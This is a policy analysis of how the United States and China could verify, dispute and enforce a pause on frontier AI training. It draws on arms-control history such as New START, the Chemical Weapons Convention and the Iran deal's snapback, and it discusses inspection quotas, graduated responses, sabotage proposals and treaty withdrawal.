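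The commission worked well in 1976. The Soviet Union had promised to dismantle old missile launchers as new submarines replaced them, and it missed a deadline. Before the Americans could raise the matter, the Soviet side admitted in the commission that it had not finished dismantling 41 launchers. It promised to finish by June 1 and agreed to an American demand that no more of the replacement submarines begin sea trials until then. It kept both promises. Moscow might have found the same admission too damaging to make in public.

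The same body couldn't settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. In the launcher case, the facts were visible, the remedy was easy and the Soviet Union wanted to keep the agreement, so the two sides needed only a place to talk. But Moscow was defending a false account of the radar's purpose, and the commission had no way to overrule it. Privacy also made people at home suspicious, because they couldn't tell whether a complaint had been settled or buried.

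The New START treaty of 2010, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, created a similar commission and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases without having to justify them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how these arrangements broke down. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. The commission held no session after October 2021, and Russia postponed one planned for Cairo in November 2022 a day before it was due to start. The United States formally accused Russia of noncompliance in January 2023. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

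A party can stop a two-member commission from acting by staying away. An AI agreement should provide that if one side misses a session, the case goes to the technical body without that side.

#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* gives a suspected state ten days to answer a request for clarification. The answer must include enough information to resolve the doubt and explain how that information resolves it. If the accuser is still dissatisfied, the organization's council may have experts examine the evidence and write a factual report. After 60 days without a resolution, or sooner if the matter is urgent, the accuser can ask for a special session of all member states.

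A deadline doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In October 2021, 45 countries used this article to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied on time, but largely with questions of its own.

The convention also allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another state's request. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The council can stop the visit only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. The host may protect secrets unrelated to the convention, and it can negotiate over access for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive, which is long enough to remove a good deal of evidence.

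No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a source. The accuser also risks a retaliatory request, and if the inspectors find nothing, the visit will seem to clear the accused. Governments may also have saved challenge inspections for a case important enough to justify those risks, and the longer they waited, the more dramatic a request would have seemed.

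*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. A request would have been a reasonable test of the procedure, but a legal right of access might not have led to prompt access. A separate fact-finding team, which Syria had agreed to admit, reached one of the attack sites only on April 21, two weeks after the attack.

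#### The Iran deal

The Iran nuclear deal, formally the JCPOA (2015), set up a Joint Commission of Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. According to the deal's *Joint Commission* annex, the commission would meet every quarter, and also within a week of a request, or within three days if the matter was urgent.

The Iran nuclear deal had a special rule for suspected undeclared sites. Iran and the UN's nuclear inspectors had 14 days to agree on access. If they couldn't, the deal's commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do, by consensus or by five votes out of eight, and Iran had three days to comply. The Western participants had exactly five votes, so Iran, Russia and China couldn't block them. After the United States left in 2018, the Western participants had only four votes.

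Other disputes followed a longer path, described in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020). The commission had 15 days to resolve the dispute, and foreign ministers had another 15. A three-member advisory board, with one member from each side and one independent, could give a nonbinding opinion alongside the ministers' talks or instead of them. The commission then had five more days. The participants could extend the two 15-day periods by consensus, as often and for as long as they agreed to.

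Britain, France and Germany opened a dispute against Iran under the JCPOA on January 14, 2020. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* records an extension on January 23 and an indefinite one on February 4. The delay came at least partly from the accusers, who wanted more time for diplomacy, but it left everyone unsure whether the dispute deadlines still applied.

If talks failed, a participant could go to the UN Security Council, which had endorsed the deal and lifted its earlier sanctions in *Resolution 2231* (2015). Unless the council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they returned automatically, or "snapped back". Any permanent member that wanted sanctions could therefore restore them by vetoing that resolution, whereas normally a permanent member can use its veto to protect an accused state.

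The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had lost the right when it left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on August 28, 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. On September 19 a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favor and nine against. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin on September 26. The sanctions returned on the evening of September 27, New York time.

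Russia and China rejected the result. At the start of September, their foreign ministers had joined Iran's in a letter that called the European move "legally and procedurally flawed". The ministers argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had not completed its dispute process. The Europeans cited the dispute they had opened in January 2020, so the indefinite extension became a legal problem five years later. On October 18, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule and that the old sanctions were not in force.

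The snapback worked as intended, because no veto stopped it. But two major powers, one of them Iran's largest oil customer, said they weren't bound by it. The full 65-day process would also be far too slow for AI, because the 40,000 chips in the factory could complete 90% of a 10^26 FLOP training run in that time.

### When the accused has a veto

Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, and the accused has no vote, whereas the MIRI draft requires every council member to agree. China could therefore veto the inspection of the factory. If it allowed the visit, it could reject individual inspectors, because the accused and the accuser must both approve the team. If the inspectors found 40,000 chips, China could still veto a finding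 that it had broken the agreement. The United States could do the same for a site in Texas, but Brazil, which has no seat on the council, could veto only the choice of inspectors.

The convention's voting rule wouldn't solve this, because it excludes the accuser and the accused, and a two-member council would have nobody left to vote.

A chair who controls only the schedule is more realistic than a neutral chair with a deciding vote, because Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to agree on someone and then accept that person's ruling on their national security. The scheduling chair could call meetings, declare a deadline missed and move the case to the next step. Any extension would need a new end date to be valid.

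A technical panel that reports only facts would be easier to accept. In 2018, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain, international chemical weapons experts confirmed which toxic chemical Britain had found but didn't answer the main question of who had made it. A pause with numerical limits would need less interpretation, since a report of 40,000 working chips at an address missing from China's register would be enough to show a breach.

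The panel still needs access to suspected sites. The most direct way to provide it is to give each side a fixed number of inspections that need no vote. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory. Negotiators could instead guarantee that number, so that the United States and China could each choose 20 sites a year to inspect in the other's territory.

How much a quota achieves depends on how well intelligence narrows the search. If Washington had a list of 200 suspicious buildings and one hid a cluster, 20 random visits would have a 10% chance of finding it. With five hidden clusters on the list, the chance of finding at least one would be 41%. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection deters cheating. To have that chance of finding a single cluster with 20 visits, Washington would have to cut the list to about 62 buildings. The visits would also have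 to happen early enough to leave time for a response.

Either side could abuse a quota by using its visits to inspect the other's most sensitive military computing sites. Managed access, in which unrelated equipment is screened from view and inspectors follow agreed routes through the building, would limit the damage. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets its council consider charging an accuser for the inspection if the request was abusive. A visit shouldn't count as abuse just because inspectors find nothing, or neither side would use its quota.

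#### Consequences that follow unless someone stops them

Another remedy, suggested by snapback, is to make delay a disadvantage for the accused. Article VII of the MIRI draft already does a version of this for declared sites. If the technical body can't be confident that the chips there are being used only for permitted work, their owner must switch them off. But China or the United States could veto that order too, unless the parties exempted it from the veto.

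The rule wouldn't work on the factory itself, because China can't switch off chips it says don't exist. The agreement could instead require China to switch off an equal number of declared chips until inspectors had entered the factory. At $2 an hour each, idling 40,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1.9 million a day. An innocent government could stop the losses quickly by letting inspectors in, and the accuser could reimburse it if the accusation proved abusive.

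China might refuse to obey, as it refused to recognize the snapback. But inspectors at the declared sites could easily prove that it hadn't complied, because they could see the chips still running. Washington could then respond to a clear violation rather than an informant's claim.

The best arrangement probably combines inspection quotas, a panel that reports facts and a modest automatic penalty for delay. The two governments would probably insist on vetoes over a formal verdict and any serious penalty, and they could keep them under this arrangement. A veto over the verdict matters much less once both sides have the panel's report.

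Publication could also be the default. The panel might give its report only to the two governments for the first 30 days, so the accused has time to admit and correct a mistake, as the Soviet Union did in 1976. After that, the facts would become public unless both governments agreed to keep them private.

### Evidence from spies and satellites

Before anyone inspects the factory, Washington has to decide how much of the informant's report to show Beijing. If it shows too much, Chinese investigators may identify the informant, but if it shows too little, Beijing can dismiss the charge, as Russia dismissed the charge about its 9M729 missile. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a working group of American officials in the SALT years reviewed intelligence on possible Soviet violations and sent recommendations to the president, who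 made the final decision. An AI pause would need similar reviews that take only days.

Reporting through the technical body wouldn't protect the informant under the MIRI draft. Article X requires the body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If Japan submitted a report on the factory, China would get it. The same article also requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it doesn't explain how to do both. As a possible solution, the draft's notes mention a common intelligence-sharing rule that lets the state that supplied information control who else may see it.

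It would be unfair to find a state in breach on secret evidence it had no chance to answer. The parties should therefore let secret intelligence support a request for inspection but base any finding only on evidence that both sides can examine.

Nuclear inspectors did something similar in North Korea. Their laboratory analysis suggested that the country had separated plutonium several times, not once, as it had declared. In February 1993 they showed their governing board American satellite photographs of a suspected waste site. The evidence persuaded the board to back a special inspection, but North Korea refused to let the inspectors into the site and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

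An inspection quota avoids much of the problem, because a state using its quota doesn't have to explain its choices. Washington could inspect the factory and four other sites picked at random, and Beijing couldn't tell which visit followed a tip. This would use a quarter of the year's inspections, which is a lot but reasonable to protect a valuable source. Washington could also buy a commercial satellite photograph of the factory and share it instead of a classified one. The photograph would show the cooling equipment but not the chips.

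Sometimes the accused can replace the accuser's evidence with its own. Lawfare describes computing methods that let one party run an agreed check on private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. A Chinese company could use such a method to show that its logs contained no training run above the limit. Dong similarly argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without disclosing anything about a model's weights or data. Dong works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the idea has some support on the Chinese side. But these proofs cover only the computers that supply the records, so even perfect proofs from every declared data center would not settle the question about the factory.

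### What both governments might accept

On November 24, 2026, a group that included Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They recommend turning broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. In the factory case, these might be a visit by inspectors, a cryptographic proof from the chips' owner and monitoring equipment in the building.

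Shih and colleagues write that these mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical ones both governments would accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and companies. They also want the two countries to develop the technology in ways that both can trust. This trust matters for rulings as well as monitoring, because a government that distrusts a sensor will reject any finding based on it.

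Other analysts see political and institutional obstacles. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, considers binding, enforceable agreements probably impossible for now and proposes the more modest "AI safety in parallel". The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government yet has the institutions that a joint technical body would need. Each would have to decide which agency answers a notice, who may order a company to admit inspectors and who can release classified evidence. Until they do, officials could miss a 36-hour deadline because they are still arguing over who should reply.

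The two governments could practice the early steps without agreeing to a pause. Officials could use September's incident channel to send each other test questions and time the replies. The questions could concern imaginary threats to national security, since the two sides proposed the channel for incidents of that kind (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Later they could rehearse an inspection at one volunteered data center in each country, with a few servers deliberately left off the register for the inspectors to find.

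## Choosing a response to suspected defection

Washington has to decide how to respond whatever inspectors find in the factory in western China, and it may have to decide before they get in. The simplest policy is to end the pause at the first confirmed breach, after which both sides may train whatever they like. The alternative is to escalate in steps. Washington would begin with questions and extra inspections, then resume a limited amount of training to match the suspected violation, then restrict trade. It would resume full training only if Beijing still refused to comply.

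If the first breach ends the pause, a cheater can't negotiate the penalty or treat it as a fee for cheating. But then any company that breaks the rules can end the pause, and governments have less reason to admit violations. The Soviet Union would hardly have admitted in 1976 that it had missed a deadline for dismantling missile launchers if the admission had ended the agreement. A ladder of graduated responses avoids these problems but gives a cheater more time. A state could also commit a series of violations that are each too small to justify the next step.

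Matched partial resumption is the hardest step to get right. If China seemed to be hiding 40,000 chips, Washington would let American companies use 40,000 for forbidden training, and stop them when China stopped. That removes much of the cheater's advantage without starting an unrestricted race. But estimates of a site's capacity can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4. If each side matched the highest plausible figure to be safe, 40,000 chips would grow to 56,000 in the first response, 78,000 in the second, and more than 200,000 by the fifth. The parties should therefore match the lowest figure that the evidence supports.

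### Repeated games with mistakes

A long pause resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each would gain in any single round by cheating. Gan's scores apply to a single contest. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Suppose instead that the countries earn these scores every quarter, and that both governments review the evidence and choose again each time.

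If nobody ever made a mistake, strict retaliation would work well. Each side would pause until the other advanced, and then race forever. A cheater would gain 0.7 in one quarter and lose 1.5 in every later one. But suppose that at each review each side has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

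1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.75%

An error therefore triggers strict retaliation after about ten reviews on average (1 ÷ 0.0975), or two and a half years. The chance of this happening in the first year is 34%. Cutting the error rate to 1% would extend the average to about 50 reviews.

Tit-for-tat is a milder policy in which each side copies what the other seemed to do last time. It doesn't end the pause for good, but a single error starts a cycle of retaliation. If Washington wrongly thinks that China has cheated and resumes training for a quarter, China resumes training the next quarter, just as Washington returns to pausing, and the two keep alternating. Each side's payoff averages 1.9 until another error either ends the cycle or sets both racing.

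Generous tit-for-tat lets some apparent breaches go. Per Molander, in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985), and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992), studied how often a player can forgive without inviting exploitation. Let T be the score for cheating alone, R for cooperating together, P for cheating together and S for cooperating alone. The highest safe probability of forgiving is the smaller of these two numbers:

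1 − (T − R) ÷ (R − S) = 1 − 0.7 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 63%

(R − P) ÷ (T − P) = 1.5 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 68%

The first number makes a single act of cheating unprofitable, because the cheater gains 0.7 at once but loses 1.9 in the next quarter if the other side retaliates. The second makes constant cheating unprofitable. With these payoffs, a government can forgive up to about 63% of apparent breaches.

The rule assumes mistakes are very rare. If each side also overlooks 5% of real breaches, the limit falls to about 59%. The table shows the long-run average scores under those error rates.

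| Response to an apparent breach | Each side's score if both follow the policy | Score of a rival that always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Race forever | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Forgive one in three | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Forgive 59% | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Forgiving more than a third of apparent breaches helps two honest governments very little and helps a cheater a good deal, so a 63% forgiveness rate is a poor target even where it is safe. No government would draw lots to decide whether to retaliate. Responding to every apparent breach at about two-thirds of full strength would have a similar effect and be much easier to explain.

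### When there may be no next round

All of this assumes that the cheater will still be vulnerable to punishment in the next round. If one breakout could give a country a decisive lead, later rounds might not matter. The 40,000 chips in the factory could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days, less than the time between two quarterly reviews.

Forgiveness is also risky against slower projects. Suppose a hidden project takes a year and each of four reviews has a 40% chance of detecting it. If Washington responds to every detection, the project has a 13% chance of finishing without a response. That chance rises to 29% if Washington forgives a third of the time, and to 53% if it forgives 63% of the time.

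If a breakout would be decisive, resuming also makes sense at a lower level of suspicion than the 79% calculated from Gan's scores. If missing a breakout were ten times as bad as resuming by mistake, the threshold would be 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 15), or 9%. The 17% suspicion after a single satellite image in the earlier example would then justify ending the pause, even though a complying state would probably set off such an alarm within a year.

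A government worried about a decisive breakout should act early and firmly, but in ways it can undo within days. It can demand entry to the factory within 24 hours, require China to switch off 40,000 declared chips until inspectors are inside, and have its own companies prepare to restart. Preparing helps because the time a country needs to restart reduces the time it has left to respond. Washington should announce these preparations, since Beijing might mistake secret ones for cheating.

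### What the law allows on suspicion

International law makes some of these steps easier to justify than others. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state may take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its obligations toward a state that has wronged it to make that state comply. Countermeasures require a prior breach, and a state that wrongly believes there was one may itself be in breach. They must not involve force, and they must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must normally ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate first, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

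In 1997, the International Court of Justice applied the proportionality rule to a dispute over the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The court held that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. By the same reasoning, the United States couldn't respond to an undeclared cluster of 24 chips with a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Such a run would also be hard to reverse, because halting it wouldn't erase what the developers had learned.

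A state can take an unfriendly step without proving a breach if the step violates none of its legal obligations. Washington could stop selling certain chips to China on suspicion alone, as long as this broke no trade agreement. Resuming training would also break no treaty if the pause rested only on political pledges. Under a binding treaty, Washington would need an actual breach before it resumed training even partially, unless the text allowed it to respond to weaker evidence. Negotiators should include that permission and list what evidence is enough for each step.

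### Sabotage and strikes

Article XII of the MIRI draft permits much more than countermeasures. It lets a party take "protective actions" if there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers. Except in emergencies, the party must first try steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the executive council reviews the action afterward.

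Scher and colleagues argue that states would sometimes act this way whatever a treaty said, citing Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They also argue that explicit rules make deterrence clearer and abuse less likely. They hope that parties will wait for a ruling before they act because the draft's deadlines are short.

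Ambiguous evidence could easily trigger Article XII. The draft doesn't define "credible", and the state that wants to act judges whether the evidence qualifies. If a defense ministry thought a violation was 20% likely, one image of cooling equipment would raise that to 50%, which some officials would call credible. The later review offers little protection, because the United States could veto criticism of an American strike. China would already have promised not to retaliate, but it would be reckless to count on that promise if the strike hit a factory uninvolved in any violation.

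Article XII also has a weak legal basis. It relies on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defense, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. The article also covers states outside the agreement, but a treaty can't take away the rights of a country that never signed it.

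Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal from 2025, doesn't need a treaty. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking data centers. Its proponents believe that this threat already exists. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a think tank, breaks the argument into three claims:

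1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will therefore sabotage American projects to prevent this.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

If all three hold, the United States won't develop superintelligence alone. Supporters also conclude that it is probably safest for both countries to advance slowly together while the threat of sabotage remains.

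The third claim seems the weakest, because an American president who had just lost a data center might instead move the project underground or strike back. The second depends on China noticing the project in time and being able to stop it. Sabotage can also fail as a signal. Large training runs often break down, so Washington might not notice covert sabotage, or might blame China for an ordinary fault.

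Weak evidence could trigger MAIM more easily than it could trigger any other proposal here, because rivals are supposed to act before a project succeeds and nobody has agreed what counts as a bid for dominance. A pause could reduce that danger by setting numerical limits for both sides. A rival that saw a training run stay below 10^24 FLOP would have less reason to sabotage it.

### Disabling each other's chips

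Plan A tries to make this kind of threat less violent. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the plan, describes two ways to make new computing power easy to destroy if the deal fails. New American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States could also build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's with less risk of a world war. Computing power from before the deal would survive, so a renewed race would start from roughly the old level.

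Kokotajlo wants the destruction of computing power to harm both sides so much that neither would resort to it over a tariff. In one example, a Chinese company develops a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones. The United States would probably respond with tariffs or ordinary diplomacy rather than destroy China's computing power. Kokotajlo accepts that a danger may be ambiguous and that a state may call its rival's bluff. A future president might decide superintelligence was now safe and go ahead, while other governments were too unsure of the danger to wreck the world economy in response.

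Forethought considers this reluctance the plan's most serious weakness. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching nuclear missiles would, under Plan A, stop China from punishing an American breach, because the United States would then destroy China's data centers. Punishment would also worsen China's relative position. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. If only the reserves from before the deal survived, the American advantage would grow from about 2:1 to 10:1. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would make up most of the physical economy by then.

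Forethought suggests, as a possible fix, that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centers automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but any false alarm would be a disaster. Even a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each month would have an 11% chance of at least one within ten years.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A gives the two governments no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous AI project may be visible only to experts who disagree with one another. The essay adds that a government might disable its rival's chips for unrelated reasons, such as its own economy depending on them less. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team would welcome a better procedure, and that even this loose arrangement is better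 than none. Friedman doubts that deliberate vulnerability produces stability, and notes that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests.

Humans deciding how to respond probably wouldn't order full destruction on ambiguous evidence, but they might not on strong evidence either. The codes that keep chips running would be more useful for smaller penalties. For example, China could withhold them from 40,000 American chips for a week, which would be proportionate and reversible. This would require reliable locks that today's chips lack, and a hidden cluster built without the locks would keep running.

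### Trade pressure

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "trade throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Washington could also use this pressure after a suspected breach. It would first have to ease the pressure when China joined, or it would have little left to threaten.

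Of the proposed responses, trade pressure is the one a government could most easily use on weak evidence without causing a disaster. The accuser may not need to prove a breach, and it can lift a restriction the next day. But governments restrict trade for many reasons. The United States tightened chip controls in November 2026 with no pause in force, and during a pause China might not know whether a new restriction was a response to suspected cheating. The United States should therefore name the suspected breach when it imposes a restriction, and the restriction should end automatically when China provides the agreed access or explanation.

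It is less clear whether trade pressure would work. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that within a year of tighter American chip controls, SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. China also controls much of the world's supply of rare earths and could retaliate. Trade restrictions act slowly, while the factory needs only 72 days, so they suit a long refusal to admit inspectors better than a breakout already under way.

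### Whether suspicion ends a freeze

In the same Australian essay, Muhammad Amir objects more broadly that a freeze requires each side to give up an advantage on faith, and that "it fails the moment one suspects defection". He prefers measures that help a state whatever its rival does, such as crisis hotlines and human control over lethal force.

The nuclear test moratorium is a clear counterexample, since it survived two open Soviet tests at the start and lasted almost three years, despite seismic signals that the United States couldn't explain. A government always has some suspicion of its rival, so the choice depends on whether continuing the pause is still better than racing. On Gan's scores, continuing is better until cheating becomes quite likely.

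A pause also doesn't have to depend on trust. *Introducing Plan A* assumes that each side will cheat if it can, and relies on audits. But Amir's objection has force where inspectors can see little, as with small research projects, and where one missed breakout would be decisive. It is strongest if a government's only options are to trust its rival completely or quit.

### Matching the response to the evidence and the time left

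The parties could agree in advance on a response for each combination of evidence and time left, which is how long the suspected project would still need to reach the prohibited result. The table describes evidence by type rather than by probability.

| Evidence | More than a year left | Three months to a year | Less than three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unexplained signal | Written question, with five days to answer | Written question and closer satellite monitoring | Written question and an inspection from the yearly quota |
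| Two signals without a common cause | Inspection within a month | Inspection within a week | Inspection within 24 hours; matching number of declared chips off until then |
| Host keeps inspectors out past the deadline | Matching chips off; trade restrictions | The same, plus announced preparations to restart | Matched partial resumption |
| Verified breach that the government has stopped | Model sealed; chips off to offset the gain | The same | The same, with inspectors staying on site |
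| Verified breach that continues | Matched partial resumption and trade restrictions | The same, then full resumption after 30 days | Full resumption |

Each step should start automatically when a deadline passes, as the Iran deal's snapback did, so that the accused can't veto it. A second verified breach within two years could bring the response one row further down the table, to discourage a series of small violations. Unlike formal withdrawal, full resumption would leave the agreement in place, and a party would have to pause again once its rival complied. Sabotage and military strikes don't belong in the table, because a state can't undo them if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

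In the factory case, Washington has an informant's report and satellite images, and the two are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. If the report is right about the 40,000 chips, the project could take less than three months. China would therefore have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and switch off 40,000 declared chips until the inspectors were inside. If they found ordinary industrial machinery, China would have lost about $1.9 million in computing time and could switch the chips back on that day. If they found a company's secret cluster, Beijing could limit the response by closing the cluster and sealing the model. If Beijing kept the inspectors out, American companies could start forbidden training on 40,000 chips of their own, but only until inspectors got in and confirmed that no forbidden run was under way.

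## Withdrawing from the pause or agreeing to resume

Resuming training in response to a breach does not end the pause, so a government that wants to be free of it altogether needs another way to leave. The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes the most relevant ones. Parties may end a treaty as its text provides or by common consent. If the text has no exit clause, a party can leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

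A well-drafted pause could end in four ways:

| How it ends | Who decides | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody, unless both governments agree to an extension | That the date has arrived |
| Agreed release | Both governments, or a body they have appointed | That an agreed condition holds, such as a passed safety test |
| Termination for breach | The injured government, although the accused may object | A serious violation by the rival |
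| Supreme-interest withdrawal | The government that wants to leave | Usually its reasons, which nobody else has to accept |

New START expired in February 2026. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* set a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. After that, only a new agreement could have kept its limits in force.

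Withdrawal requires the least proof, so a government will be tempted to withdraw when it can't prove a breach or persuade its rival to agree to a release.

### The supreme-interest clause

The supreme-interest clause dates from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The American and British draft listed events that would justify leaving, including a violation by another party and a nuclear explosion by an outside state that might jeopardize the leaving state's security. *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) explains why the list was dropped. Washington wanted an exit because some senators might insist on a right to resume testing if China tested. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, thought that any state could drop obligations that conflicted with its supreme interests, and he wanted no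 wording that hinted at China. The negotiators settled on "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty".

China tested in the atmosphere a year after the treaty took effect, and the United States stayed in. Later treaties copied the vague phrase but changed the terms of notice:

| Treaty | Notice | Who receives it | Must it give reasons? | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
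| Partial test ban, 1963 | 3 months | All parties | No | Nobody |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 3 months | All parties and the UN Security Council | Yes | North Korea |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The other party | Yes | United States, 2001 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 months | The other party | Yes | United States, 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | All parties, the organization's council and the Security Council | Yes | Nobody |
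| New START, 2010 | 3 months | The other party | Yes | Nobody |

#### North Korea's 89 days

In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had backed a special inspection there. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the agency's inspectors of bias. After 89 days, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended the notice. On January 10, 2003, it revived the notice and announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had only one day of the notice period left to serve, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011).

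Bunn and Timerbaev, who both helped negotiate the NPT, find North Korea's reasons inadequate. Military exercises in South Korea were routine, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from the country in 1991. They also argue that bias among inspectors, even if real, would be unrelated to the treaty's subject matter. That seems too strict, because the treaty relies on inspections to show that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

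No outside body ruled on North Korea's reasons for withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In February 2003 the inspectors' board found North Korea in further noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council. The council took no action on the withdrawal because China and Russia wanted negotiations, and China would probably have vetoed an order. By 2011, the NPT's members had still not issued a statement on whether the withdrawal was valid.

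An AI pause could prevent the same trick with one sentence: a suspended notice lapses, and any later withdrawal starts a new notice period.

#### The United States and the ABM Treaty

In its note of December 13, 2001, reprinted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States justified leaving by citing the spread of weapons of mass destruction to other states and to groups willing to use them, and the development of long-range missiles by several countries. It did not accuse Russia of anything. The threats it cited had built up over years and came from outside the treaty. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. On this precedent, a president could leave an AI pause because a third country was building large data centers, even if China had complied perfectly.

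When Russia's parliament approved the START II arms treaty in April 2000, the law named an American exit from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event that would let Russia withdraw from START II, according to Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000). The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. The parties to an AI pause could publish lists of such events when they ratify it. A list wouldn't bind the rival, but it would show which events to avoid.

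#### Russia's suspension of New START

In February 2023 Russia suspended New START instead of withdrawing, so it did not have to give three months' notice and could return whenever it liked. *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* (Parsie, 2024) interprets the suspension as an attempt to gain leverage over American policy on Ukraine.

Russia made two legal arguments: that the United States had committed a material breach, and that American hostility amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances (*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, 2023). On the alleged breach, Russia had long complained that it couldn't confirm the conversion of 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers to non-nuclear use (Bugos, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, 2023). The United States answered that Russia was free to examine them.

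The second argument was weaker. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a change of circumstances counts only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Two of the treaty's American negotiators replied that aid to Ukraine had not changed the basis of the treaty or the extent of its obligations. They were probably right, since the treaty allowed Russia 1,550 deployed warheads both before and after the invasion.

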